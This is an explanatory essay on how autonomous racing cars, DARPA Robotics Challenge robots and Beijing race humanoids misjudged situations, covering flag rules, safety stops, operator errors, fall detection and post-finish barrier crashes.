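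The planner steered the car sharply right to avoid it. The planner's grip limits were correct only if the banking helped the car turn, as it does in the left-hand bends of an oval, but a right turn on a banked straight works against the slope. The rear tyres lost their grip and the car spun.

A human defender would have held the inner line, as the rules required, because the only rival was plainly alongside. Betz and colleagues list four causes, including the delay, the fixed matching distance and the grip limits. The team had known about all four weaknesses and had accepted them as trade-offs against other aspects of performance. Betz and colleagues don't mention the lack of a plausibility check, although an object detected in the same place as the car can only be an error.

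Raji and colleagues checked their software's estimates of a rival's position against the GPS log of TUM's car. The software missed no detections within 50 metres, but between 100 and 150 metres it missed about a third, and the worst position error was 98 metres. Its forecasts were based on the rival keeping a constant speed. Three quarters of the three-second forecasts were within 1.34 metres along the track, but the worst was off by 34 metres, and the large errors came mostly when the other car changed speed.

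### A yellow flag and a stationary car

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held its first final at the Yas Marina Circuit in April 2024, with four cars. PoliMOVE's car was leading when it spun on cold tyres and was left stranded on the track. Officials showed a yellow flag, which warns of danger ahead and forbids overtaking. According to Motor Sport's *A2RL*, the last two cars then also stopped, because their teams had programmed them not to pass any car under a yellow flag, even a stationary one. Clearing the track took 45 minutes.

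Accounts differ on what the rest of the field did. In *Everything we learned from the inaugural A2RL autonomous race*, Kanal writes that the other cars returned to the pits under a 40 km/h limit. The accounts could both be true if the cars stopped and later moved on, but neither includes logs to confirm this.

The software design makes it easy to see why a car would halt. Race control sends flags to the cars as data. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) explain in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* that TUM's software converts each flag into commands, such as a maximum speed, a following distance and whether the car may overtake. Indiana's software turns a yellow flag into a cap of 80 miles per hour. These commands leave out the reason for the flag, which is to protect a stranded car and the people recovering it. If the commands forbid overtaking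 and require a following distance, a car that obeys them must stop behind a stationary car.

Whoever wrote the rule presumably had moving cars in mind. A ban on passing keeps them in order and does no harm. A human driver would have gone slowly round the stranded car. Even behind a safety car, Formula 1 drivers may pass a car that has slowed with an obvious problem.

If Motor Sport's account is right, the cars correctly detected a stationary car and did what their programmers had written, so this was neither an ordinary software defect nor a misread situation. It was still a judgment failure, because the software put the ban on overtaking above everything else and could not recognise when the ban served no purpose. An exception for stationary cars would require the software to distinguish a stranded car from one about to move off, which Talos's software failed to do with Skynet.

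After the restart, the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia's team, Unimore, was leading when its car stopped at Turn 5. No yellow flag was out this time, and TUM's car drove past and won. The organiser, ASPIRE (2024), called the pass a "last lap overtake". Hoffmann and colleagues also describe it as the winning overtake, without mentioning that Unimore's car had stopped.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

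Unimore's engineers later explained that stop in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025). They report that the car's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, dropped out for 400 milliseconds. The lidar-based position estimate depended on them and drifted off the track. The software detected the drift, rejected the estimate and stopped the car using only a model of its motion.

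This is a form of abstention, in which a system declines to act because its confidence is too low. Stopping seems prudent, and the only consequence here was that the car was out of the race. But when the team replayed the fault in simulation, they found the car could have kept driving for a while with only a slight deviation. It would have stopped once the variance of its position estimate passed 0.03 square metres, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 centimetres. If the lidar estimate had recovered before then, the car could have stayed in the race.

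At Imola, in Italy, on 5 September 2026, a stop by another Unimore car led to a collision. According to Martins (2026), in *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros*, the car lost its lidar and radar data, could no longer locate itself accurately and made a safety stop, braking at about 1 g and losing some 35 km/h every second. The software in PoliMOVE's car, 1.5 seconds behind, detected the obstacle and began to swerve, but the car still hit Unimore's. Martins writes for a Portuguese motoring blog and cites no logs.

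Martins's conclusion that PoliMOVE had too little time and space can't be the full explanation. If two cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second stops without hitting the first as long as it starts braking before it reaches the point where the first one did. PoliMOVE had 1.5 seconds to start braking, which is a long time for a computer. Either its software was slow to detect that the car ahead was stopping, or it swerved when it should have braked, or the bend left too little grip for braking.

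Slow recognition is plausible, because racing software tends to treat rivals as if they are racing. TUM's software predicts a single path for each opponent, based partly on the fastest line round the track. In an earlier A2RL contest in 2024, it predicted that a rival would head for the inside of a bend, but the rival braked early and TUM's car ran into it. A car making an emergency stop would deviate even more from such a prediction. A human driver following closely would also be at risk, but might recognise a sudden loss of speed as a sign of trouble.

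In the A2RL final of November 2025, Unimore's car was leading when it clipped a slower car that had stopped in the middle of a corner, according to Autosport's *A2RL Season 2 Finals show a lot can happen*. The article, which was sponsored, gives no reason for the stop.

A human driver who suddenly couldn't see would slow down and try to move off the racing line. Software that has lost track of the car's position may be unable to locate the edge of the track, so it needs a fixed emergency action, and the available ones are crude. In the worst case, TUM's car brakes with its wheels straight, which is wrong in a bend. Indiana's car brakes and keeps its last steering angle, so it continues to turn after the bend ends. During practice at Indianapolis, a software freeze triggered that response as the car was leaving a turn, and it crashed.

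Driving on without good data can be worse. Lambertini and colleagues simulated an overtake at 270 km/h in which the car lost its GPS and optical sensors. With a 100-millisecond delay in the remaining position data, the car wobbled, completed the pass and stopped safely. When they raised the delay in the lidar estimate to 500 milliseconds, it hit the other car. The return of good data can also cause trouble. During testing at Indianapolis in 2021, TUM's car briefly lost GPS updates, and its estimated position jumped sideways when they returned. The car was travelling at 61 metres per second when the controller steered to correct the apparent error. A turbocharger problem was already making the engine's power surge, and the car spun 360 degrees.

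Whether to stop therefore depends on how long the position estimate will remain usable and how close the next car is. In the published descriptions, faults inside the car trigger these emergency stops, with no mention of a check for traffic behind.

### What a race rewards

Hoffmann and colleagues write that racing penalises "overly conservative policies". Lambertini and colleagues describe the trade-off this creates in setting their safety thresholds. A low threshold risks losing a race to an unnecessary stop, while a high one risks a crash. A car that stops safely does no better in the results than one that hits a wall. The main reason to stop when in doubt is therefore the repair bill, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars but matters less to a team with a generous sponsor.

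The Las Vegas format discouraged caution even more, since a team that declined to attempt a pass would lose the duel. KAIST, from South Korea, failed at a defending speed of 56 metres per second, TII EuroRacing at 60 and TUM at 67, while PoliMOVE passed at every speed and won. Raising the speed until someone fails is a good way to find the software's limit, but it also encourages teams to attempt things they have never tested. Before race day at another passing competition in the same series, one team's car had completed only five passes, none against a defender faster than 80 miles per hour. On race day it completed eight, one at 125 miles per hour. Saba, Adetunji and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles*, report that the planner then became indecisive on the final attempt, and that a fuel shortage settled the team's fourth place.

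Longer races can reward driving a little below the limit, because faster rivals may knock each other out. TUM's principal, Markus Lienkamp, told Autosport that in the 2025 final his team had wanted to be "a bit safe" on cold tyres. Unimore overtook TUM's car, as he expected, but then hit the halted car, and TUM won. At Imola, Team Kinetiz, a joint Singaporean and Emirati entry, qualified almost three seconds behind the fastest car and won by 11 seconds, according to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world's first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026). Stopping because of a doubtful sensor reading almost never improves a team's result, even if it is the right decision.

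By 2026 the cars were nearly as fast as human drivers over a single lap. A2RL puts the gap at about 10 seconds in 2024 and 1.58 seconds in 2025, and says the best lap in testing at Imola was within 0.85 seconds of a benchmark set by the professional driver Juju Noda. The cars are less reliable when racing each other, though it can go well. In January 2025, four cars in the Indy Autonomous Challenge completed a 20-lap race in Las Vegas with several overtakes and no incidents, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. At Imola, five cars reached the final. TUM withdrew its car before the start because of a brake failure, the collision eliminated two more, and the other two finished.

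## Falls and operator errors at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

The racing cars drove themselves, so their software was responsible when they misjudged a rival. But at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, teams of people directed the robots from a garage on the far side of the fairground and made many of the worst decisions.

### Eight tasks in an hour

Each robot had an hour to drive a utility vehicle down a short lane, get out, open a door and go through it, turn a valve, cut a hole in a plasterboard wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb four steps. The surprise task involved a large switch on the first day and a plug on the second. Each task was worth one point, and DARPA ranked teams on the better of two runs, by points first and then by time. The rules appear in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018), which includes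 the official account of the event by Krotkov and colleagues.

At the 2013 trials, safety lines caught the robots when they fell. DARPA banned the lines at the finals. After a fall, a team could pick up its robot and carry on, but it lost at least ten minutes.

The operators could not see the course, and the rules barred people who could see it from telling them anything except that they had scored. The operators had a fast link to the robot while it was outdoors. Once it went through the door, DARPA limited that link to one-second bursts separated by blackouts of up to 30 seconds, to simulate radio conditions inside a damaged building. The blackouts grew shorter during the run and stopped after 45 minutes. A second link stayed open throughout, but it carried only 9,600 bits per second, about as much as an old telephone modem.

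The format was meant to reward autonomy, because a robot that could keep working through a blackout would save time. The slow link partly defeated this purpose. Haynes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had been developing software to let their robot, CHIMP, navigate indoors on its own. They dropped the work when they learned that the slow link would always be open, because an operator with a map could steer more reliably.

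The robots ran under supervised autonomy. Typically, an operator marked a valve or a drill in a camera image, the software calculated its exact position, and the robot moved its arm there while keeping its balance. Team NimbRo, which came fourth, relied more on direct control, with nine people running different tasks, one of them wearing a virtual-reality headset. *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015) quotes DARPA's programme manager, Gill Pratt, calling the robots "mostly just puppets". That description is reasonable in that operators mostly decided what to do next, though it is unfair to the walking and balancing software.

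Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The South Korean university KAIST won in 44 minutes 28 seconds, ahead of IHMC, a Florida research institute, in 50:26 and the robot CHIMP in 55:15. In informal tests, a person of ordinary fitness needed about two minutes to complete the tasks. Krotkov and colleagues count 26 falls in official runs and equate this to just over half of the runs, but the share of runs with a fall was lower because IHMC's robot fell twice in one run.

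### What the teams reported

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams after the finals to explain their falls, failed tasks, long pauses and operator errors, and added observations from video of the runs. They had competed as WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, and wanted to settle an argument with Carnegie Mellon's other team. That team's robot, CHIMP, weighed about 200 kilograms, had tracks on all four limbs and stood stably without having to balance, so nobody expected it to fall. It did fall, while WPI-CMU's two-legged robot stayed up on both days. One proposed explanation was that CHIMP would also have stayed up if it had moved as slowly as WPI-CMU's robot.

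Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell or made an error because it was moving too fast, but hurrying did cause operators to make mistakes. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error, meaning one that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. No two-legged robot that fell got up again, whereas several humanoids did at the Beijing games a decade later.

These findings depend on what teams chose to disclose, and most teams did not publish logs that an outsider could check. The count of operator errors also ends at sixth place, just above the researchers' own team. In 2015 the researchers wrote that they wanted data to "test hypotheses", but in the 2018 version, in the collection by Spenko and colleagues, they wrote that they wanted to "explore" them. They described their observations as anecdotal because there were few teams and the robots differed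 so much.

There is other good evidence for the finding about operators, though. Before the finals, CHIMP's team recorded the outcomes of 298 task attempts on a practice course. Of the 37 failures, 22 were operator errors, ten were software failures, four were hardware failures and one was a task that had been set up wrongly. Ten of the operator errors made the robot fall or get stuck. An engineering team has good reason to count failures accurately when it is deciding what to fix next.

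The finding about speed is a little too strong. On the stairs, CHIMP's tracks kept slipping off the top step because of dust. The operators halved its speed for the third attempt, and it climbed the stairs. Slower movement helped correct this error, although the robot had not fallen.

Operators also make it harder to judge a robot's software by its results, because a bad command can topple a robot whose software is sound, and a watchful operator can stop a robot that is about to go wrong. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *No Falls, No Resets* that their planning software often produced unusable arm movements, so a person had to check each one. On the first day, their robot put a foot down across two cinder blocks instead of on one, but the operators noticed and stopped it. CHIMP's operators noticed that its right arm was not where the software showed it, and switched to the left. Only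 the arm movements were clearly the software's fault. The bad step may have come from the robot's heel touching the ground too early, and CHIMP's fall earlier in the run had knocked its arm out of calibration. Any of these problems could have cost a point or caused a fall, but none of them shows up in the scores.

### Which failures were failures of judgment

The documented failures have quite different causes. The table shows which of them count as judgment failures.

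| Team | What happened | Reported cause | Judgment failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIST-NEDO (Japan) | Fell while coming off the rough terrain | Software misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm | Yes, a misread situation |
| KAIST | Had trouble with the drill | The bit was slightly longer than the one in practice | Probably |
| IHMC | Fell backwards on the cinder blocks | Operators had not selected the right walking settings | No, operator error |
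| IHMC | Fell on the stairs | Haste, a bug and perhaps damage from the earlier fall | Unclear |
| CHIMP | Fell forwards through the door | Operators adjusted its knees while its arms were stretched out | No, operator error |
| CHIMP | Crashed the car | The robot lost contact with its operators | No, but the software lacked a safe response |

The AIST-NEDO fall is the clearest case. A walking robot shifts its weight on a schedule, so if a foot lands earlier or later than planned, the weight is in the wrong place. No operator mistake is on record, and a person looking at a remote scan would probably not have spotted a 4-centimetre error.

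KAIST's trouble with the drill fits the definition if the software used the old bit length and so miscalculated the position of the tip. But Atkeson and colleagues say only that the longer bit "caused problems", and the operators may have been the ones relying on the old length.

The falls of the robot entered by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) show how several causes can combine. The robot was an Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid that seven of the teams used. When an Atlas steps forward and down, its back ankle can reach the end of its range. The pressure then moves to the front edge of that foot, and the robot can no longer control its balance. IHMC knew about this and had settings to prevent it by making the robot lean and stand taller. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) explains that the operators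 did not realise that the step that led to a fall needed those settings. The operators made the mistake, but the software also accepted a step that the ankle could not safely make.

After a reset, the robot crossed the blocks and reached the stairs with little time left. It was moving erratically, which the team thinks the first fall caused, and it fell again on the first step. The team then used the log to find a bug in the stair-climbing code. IHMC had an automated testing system and had practised several times a day on a replica course without finding it. The team does not say what the bug did, so it is unclear whether this was a judgment failure. The programmers fixed the code overnight, and the robot climbed the stairs the next day.

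CHIMP's fall is the best documented because its team published a timeline. The robot leaned hard on the door while opening it, and its knees sagged. When the door swung open, the operators decided to take the robot through by direct control. Its arms were still reaching forward when they made a small correction to its knees. That tipped the robot past its point of balance, and within five seconds it was lying in the doorway with one arm pinned underneath. The software could estimate the robot's centre of gravity, but the team made little use of this during the run. A warning before the operators sent the command might have prevented the fall.

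CHIMP was the only robot to get up after a fall without being lifted. When the rules did not yet let people lift a fallen robot, its developers had chosen to work on recovering from falls instead of preventing them. Under its operators' direction, CHIMP rolled over, freed its arm and got back onto its tracks. The whole episode took nine and a half minutes, only half a minute less than the ten-minute penalty. In a real disaster, where nobody could have gone in to lift the robot, getting up would have let it continue the mission.

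### Losing the link

On the second day, CHIMP's operators lost contact with the robot during several tasks, including the drive, when the full link should have been working. Atkeson and colleagues, who were on a rival team, understood that CHIMP crashed the car when it "could have easily autonomously stopped". Haynes and colleagues, from CHIMP's own team, do not mention a crash in their account of the day, but they confirm a network fault that seemed to stop commands from reaching the robot. They traced it to their own set-up, which had worked with six operator stations in testing but failed with the eight used at the finals.

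A person was driving by teleoperation, and no software was deciding whether to go on when the commands stopped, so the crash was not strictly a judgment failure. The error came much earlier, when CHIMP's team chose what to build. The team had long experience with driverless vehicles and considered making the robot able to drive on its own, but dropped the idea early because an operator could steer over the slow link, which was supposed to be always available.

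A simple rule would have helped, such as stopping the car if no command arrives for a second or two. There was no other traffic to make stopping dangerous, as there can be on a racetrack. The rule is easy to overlook because it does nothing while the link works. WPI-CMU's robot held a set speed by itself while a person steered, and the team's description of its driving system does not mention a stop for a lost link either.

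WPI-CMU also lost contact on the second day, for at least six minutes, but its robot was standing in front of the stairs at the time. The robot stayed where it was, and the team lost only time. The team later regretted not programming it to start the next task by itself. That might have saved the six minutes, but the robot would have climbed the stairs with nobody able to stop it, which is much riskier than waiting.

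### How WPI-CMU's robot avoided falling

WPI-CMU's robot, another Atlas, was the only one that attempted every task on both days without falling or needing anyone to touch it. It scored 14 of the 16 available points. Its success was partly due to software that detected when the robot was about to push itself over.

Atkeson and colleagues argue that researchers had concentrated too much on robots that someone shoves, when robots more often topple because of something they are doing themselves. A robot that leans on a drill too hard, for instance, pushes itself backwards. The team's software estimated such forces by comparing how the robot's body was moving with how it should have moved if nothing were pushing on it. It then calculated a "corrected capture point":

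$$\text{CCP} = c + \dot{c}\sqrt{\frac{z}{g}} + \Delta$$

*c* is the point on the ground below the robot's centre of mass, *ċ* is how fast that point is moving, *z* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is gravitational acceleration. The first two terms give the ordinary capture point, roughly where the robot would have to put its weight to stop. The correction, Δ, accounts for outside forces and errors in the software's model of how the robot's mass is distributed. A steady horizontal push equal to 5% of the robot's weight moves the corrected capture point by 5 centimetres if the centre of mass is a metre up.

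A standing robot balances by changing where its feet press on the ground. The corrected capture point drifts away from the centre of that pressure, faster the farther away it gets. To push the point back, the robot has to move the centre of pressure beyond it. The centre of pressure cannot leave the area covered by the feet, so once the point is outside that area, the robot must take a step or fall.

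The software therefore marked out a safe region somewhat smaller than this area. If the point left the region while the robot was using its arms, the software cancelled all planned arm movements and held the robot in its current pose, with balance control still running. A person then took over.

Simpler warning signs worked less well. The position of the centre of mass usually gave a warning too late because it does not account for speed. The ordinary capture point does not account for outside forces. The centre of pressure was noisy and gave too many false alarms. In one episode, it indicated a second fall while the robot was recovering.

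That episode happened during the drill task on the second day. As the robot started to cut, its right forearm broke. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and began to push the robot over backwards. The corrected capture point left the safe region, the robot froze, and an operator moved it back to a stable position. The team lost the point for the wall but went on to the next task. The software responded well to this hardware fault without having to detect that the forearm had broken.

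During the rehearsal, the padded cage around the robot's head caught on the door frame as the robot stepped sideways through. Just before the robot was due to lift a foot, the software detected a large sideways force and stopped it with both feet on the ground. The operators then worked the robot free. The software had evidently misread the situation by using a wrong estimate of how much room the head needed, but the force check did not depend on that estimate and prevented a fall.

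WPI-CMU's robot froze, abstaining from further action that could make the problem worse, and waited for someone who could see more of it. The recovery routine in Cornell's car Skynet did almost the opposite, relaxing the car's safety limits and trying again. People do not always choose the safer course either. When one of CHIMP's arms caught on the car on the first day, its operators tried, among other things, to move the robot away while it was still attached, and nearly pulled it over.

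The method works only when the robot has a position it can safely hold and a person can be reached. While the robot was walking, the corrected capture point moved around so much that it was harder to use as a warning, and people caught the bad step on the cinder blocks. The team switched fall detection off while the robot climbed out of the car, because the robot was touching the car in several places and the software could not reliably find a safe response. The operators therefore had to catch any mistake themselves during one of the most difficult tasks.

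IHMC had a similar system that involved the operator sooner. It beeped when the capture point was off by about 2 centimetres, beeped faster as the error grew, and stopped the arms at 4 centimetres. The team said this prevented some falls and that operators no longer had to check every movement three times for collisions. It also found that its robot walked faster and fell less often when a fall would not be fatal, because the operators behaved differently. This is one team's impression, but it suggests that nervous operators, like hurried ones, cause falls.

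### Points or speed

CHIMP's operators tried to get the best time they could. The WPI-CMU operators wanted points and were content to use the whole hour, and they finished their first run with about 30 seconds to spare. Their robot took a step every four seconds, although it could walk reliably at five times that rate. The slow gait let it pause at any moment and gave the operators time to react.

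Only the better of each team's two runs counted. CHIMP completed all eight tasks on the first day and failed to finish on the second, so it still came third and won $500,000. WPI-CMU's robot came seventh, with two nearly identical runs. A team sending a robot into a damaged reactor would also care a great deal about the worse run.

Caution was not necessarily a losing strategy. The closest thing to an experiment is IHMC's pair of runs, with the same robot on the same course on consecutive days. The robot fell twice on the first day. On the second, the team deliberately went "slow and steady" and completed all eight tasks, though in a much longer time than it thought it could achieve. The team had also corrected the bug and its walking settings overnight, so the improvement can't be attributed to the slower pace alone.

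Carnegie Mellon's robot CHIMP was not moving fast when it fell, but it might have stayed up if its operators had taken more time at the door. They had reason to hurry because they had already spent more than eight minutes freeing its arm from the car.

### The "bust" and the blooper videos

About a month after the finals, Erik Sofge called the event a failure in Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. He emphasized the falls, but his stronger complaint was that DARPA had lowered its demands. In 2012 it had proposed that robots climb an industrial ladder and break through a concrete panel, but by 2015 they were climbing four steps and cutting plasterboard. Three months before the finals, Pratt said in a briefing that fallen robots would have to get up on their own, then conceded that teams might be able to lift them for a time penalty. Sofge wanted DARPA to hold another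 contest that required robots to fall.

Others had already defended the robots. Brad Templeton, in Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015), pointed out that the 2013 trials produced few good videos of falls because tethers had caught the robots. He also thought the robots now needed much less remote control. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* noted that 19 teams had scored and ten had taken more than half of the available points. Ackerman, in *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall*, thought that falls were to be expected and that CHIMP's recovery was exactly what a disaster robot should be able to do.

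Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the finals with. They were a clear advance on the trials, when robots had up to half an hour for each task and a safety line to catch them, but they fell far short of what DARPA had advertised in 2012. Sofge is right that they fell short, but this mainly shows that the original plan was unrealistic. He himself noted that DARPA's first desert race was similarly disappointing, three years before self-driving cars were driving through a mock town.

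Atkeson and colleagues complained that the most popular videos of the event showed robots falling without explaining why. DARPA's own compilation had 140,000 views in its first month, and one from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had 1.4 million. They wanted such videos to include some successes and the causes of the failures. But they also wrote that there was "something wrong with robotics" if most machines performed poorly as soon as their builders no longer controlled the test.

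The explanation for CHIMP's fall changes once the operators' actions are included. Sofge attributed the fall to the robot's outstretched arms and a change of two or three degrees in the slope of the floor at the doorway. On that account, the robot misjudged the ground in front of it. The team's timeline also includes a correction the operators made to the knees seconds before the fall. The slope may well have contributed, but the operators' command tipped the robot over, and spectators could not have seen that command.

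## Humanoid races and collisions in Beijing, 2025–2026

Beijing held half marathons for humanoids in April 2025 and April 2026, and track races at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August of both years. In 2015, the robots in Pomona had needed most of an hour for a course that a person could finish in about two minutes. In August 2026, a humanoid in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, and then hit a padded barrier. Reporters often say who was controlling a robot that crashed or fell, but rarely why it went wrong.

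### Sixteen months of faster running

Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that only four of 21 robots finished the first half marathon, and that one fell at the starting line, another's head came off and a third broke into pieces. Tien Kung Ultra, an X-Humanoid robot, won in about 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). Teams could change batteries and bring in a backup robot, so a finishing time could include more than one robot's running.

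The first Games, that August, were not much smoother. In the 1,500 metres, one robot's head came off on a bend, another fell and lost an arm, and some never left the start line (Smithsonian magazine, *World's First 'Robot Olympics' Featured Soccer, Kickboxing and Lots of Falling Down*, 2025). AP's *Photos of Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games* describes operators staying close to their robots to steer, hold, lift and separate them.

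By 2026 the half marathon had more than 100 teams, the Games had about four times as many robots as the year before, and the winning times had fallen sharply.

| Event | Winning time, 2025 | Winning time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 |
| 100 metres | 21.50 s (probably weighted) | 8.64 s |

The track times for 2026 come from the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). All three winners that year beat the human world record for the distance, so footage of robots staggering round the track in 2025 is a poor guide to how well they run now.

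Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, attributes the improvement to engineering and investment. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), he says the basic principles of robot walking have been known for some time. Over long distances, the main obstacle was motor heat. The phone maker Honor, whose robots dominated the 2026 half marathon, cooled their motors with a liquid system adapted from its smartphones.

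### How much autonomy was worth

At the 2025 Games, a team had to declare before each race whether its robot would run by remote control or autonomously, and it could not change its mind during the race. World Humanoid Robot Games Organising Committee's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则（第一批）* (2025) gives the formula for ranking the runners:

$$T_{\text{ranked}} = k \times T_{\text{clock}}$$

The factor *k* was 1 for remote control and 0.8 for full autonomy. An autonomous robot that ran the 1,500 metres in 8:00 would therefore have a ranked time of 6:24 (480 × 0.8 = 384 seconds) and rank ahead of a remote-controlled robot that ran it in 6:34.

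A remote-controlled H1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, won in 2025 with a time of 6:34.40. Under the ranking rules, an autonomous robot that ran 8:13 would have tied with it. Tien Kung Ultra ran without a remote control and came second, so it must have taken longer than 8:13.

The weighting factor changed the result of the 100 metres. Yu (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*, gives times of 22.08 and 24.53 seconds for two remote-controlled H1s and credits the weighting for Tien Kung Ultra's victory in 21.50. If 21.50 seconds had been its unweighted time, Tien Kung Ultra would have won without the weighting. The trade website All About Industries also reports that a remote-controlled robot was faster than the winner. The 21.50 seconds is therefore almost certainly a weighted time, which puts Tien Kung Ultra's unweighted time at about 26.9 seconds.

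News reports and the city government nevertheless compare 21.50 seconds directly with the 2026 times. This comparison probably understates the improvement, because the organisers allowed only autonomous robots in the 2026 event and did not need to adjust for control mode.

According to CGTN (2026), the 2026 half marathon applied the weighting to remote-controlled robots instead, multiplying their times by 1.2 and leaving autonomous robots' times unchanged. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first in 48:19, which became 57:59. Another Honor robot, running autonomously, finished in 50:26 and won by more than seven and a half minutes on adjusted time. Any factor above about 1.044 would have produced the same winner.

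Under the 2025 Games formula, an autonomous robot could take 25% longer than a remote-controlled rival and tie with it, while the half marathon formula allowed only 20%. The organisers chose these percentages to encourage autonomy, but some teams decided that the reward was too small. The percentages do not measure how difficult it is to run without an operator.

In Huanqiu's *春晚扭秧歌机器人在机器人运动会上夺得1500米冠军,王兴兴回应第二名没用遥控器* (2025), Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said that the H1 could run without a remote control but that the company chose remote control for speed. If Unitree cared only about its ranking, it must have expected autonomy to slow the robot by more than a quarter or make it less likely to finish. Remote control was still common at the 2026 half marathon, where only 38% of the teams had entered autonomous robots, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run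 Same Course* (2026).

### The operator struck in the 1,500 metres

The Games' best-known collision with a person happened on 15 August 2025, in the first heat of the 1,500 metres. Reports spread that a robot had knocked someone down. According to Huanqiu's account, taken from Beijing Daily, Unitree's H1 collided with an operator from another team. The robot quickly steadied itself, won the heat and placed third overall. This robot is easily confused with the H1 that won the gold medal, which a Unitree subsidiary had entered in a different heat and which hit nobody.

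Unitree was using remote control, so a person was steering the robot that hit the operator. The robot stayed up and kept running, so its balance software seems to have worked well. A Unitree operator described the collision as an unexpected event that made the robot tens of seconds slower than its best time, but he gave no cause.

Under the rules, robots raced in lanes 2, 4, 6 and 8, with an empty lane on each side, and operators had to stay in strips three metres wide along the inner and outer edges of the track. An operator in the correct place would have been at least one lane's width, 1.22 metres, from any robot in the correct lane, so either the robot had left its lane or the operator was on the track, or both.

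With a referee's permission, a team could send an operator onto the track to lift a fallen robot while the clock ran. If the team got in another robot's way, it received a 30-second penalty. A robot that left its lane and hindered another robot lost five seconds. The running rules contain no separate penalty for a robot that hits a person.

Without a published log or an official explanation, it's impossible to tell whether Unitree's operator saw the other person in time, or whether the robot had software that could have stopped it. A robot can brake automatically even when a person is steering it. If the H1 had such a system and it failed to detect a person, the collision would be partly a failure of the robot's judgment. If it had none, the fault lay with the people on the track or with the decision to let robots run near them without that protection.

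Higher speeds have made the risk of collision more serious. The winner of the 1,500 metres averaged 3.8 metres per second in 2025 and 10.6 in 2026. A robot of the same weight has almost eight times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed.

### Falls near the finish of the half marathon

Honor's robots were the fastest in the 2026 half marathon, and at least one of them fell. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reports that the remote-controlled robot fell about 100 metres from the finish but still recorded the fastest time. Scientific American, after describing the autonomous winner, reports that "the Lightning robot" hit a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to set it upright.

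The robots' names make it hard to tell whether these accounts describe the same fall or two different ones. Both of Honor's leading robots were of a type called Lightning, or Shandian in Chinese. Ara uses Shandian for the remote-controlled robot, while the German broadcaster DW uses it for the autonomous winner and calls the remote-controlled one Lightning.

Who or what was at fault depends partly on whether the robot that hit the barricade was remotely controlled or autonomous. If it was under remote control, an operator may have steered it there. If it was the autonomous winner, its software may have misjudged its position or the edge of the course. A weakened joint could also have made either robot veer and fall, and neither report gives a cause.

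If handlers helped the winner back to its feet, its run was not fully autonomous. The robot would still have steered itself over almost the whole course, which the weighting was meant to encourage, but the official time would not reflect its dependence on people to lift it after a fall.

### The barrier crashes of 2026

Robots had already crashed before the second Games opened. During a training sprint, one overshot its stopping zone, hit a protective barrier and appeared to buckle at the waist, according to Open Magazine's *Robot Olympics, Human Problems* (2026). Wells (2026), in *Robot Crashes Into Electrical Box in Viral Video*, describes another robot running into an electrical box and collapsing, and links it to Unitree. Neither article states whether a person was controlling the robot or gives a finding on the cause. Open Magazine suggests that a small calculation error can lead to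 a full-speed collision, which is true of running robots in general but isn't evidence of what caused the training crash.

The crashes during the Games are better documented. On the opening day, most robots in the 100 metres hit the padded wall beyond the finish, and one caught fire, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. Three days later, Tien Kung Ultra won its semi-final in 8.86 seconds, then hit the mat and collapsed, and a small fire appeared in its torso. Baptista, Wang and Diviggiano report that another robot broke apart during the other semi-final.

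The final on 26 August ended similarly, with the winner and several other robots hitting the barrier. Sparks flew, and staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) adds that almost all the runners left on stretchers.

The races were autonomous, and only fully autonomous robots could enter the 100 metres, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to Run in Beijing in August!* (2026). But this requirement applied only to the run itself, which was over when the robots hit the mat. Under the 2025 track rules, an operator gave an autonomous robot its start command, but the rules did not cover stopping after the finish line. It is unclear from the reports of the 2026 sprint who or what should have stopped the robots.

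Space was also short. SBS's *Faster than Usain Bolt* says that braking "was an issue" and that the organisers had placed the mat several metres beyond the line. To stop from a speed *v* within a distance *d*, a runner needs an average deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The winner of the final averaged 11.6 metres per second and was probably going faster at the line. Stopping from that average speed within 5 metres would take a deceleration of about 13 metres per second squared, more than the acceleration of gravity. Even with 10 metres, the two-legged robot would have had to brake about as hard as a car making an emergency stop.

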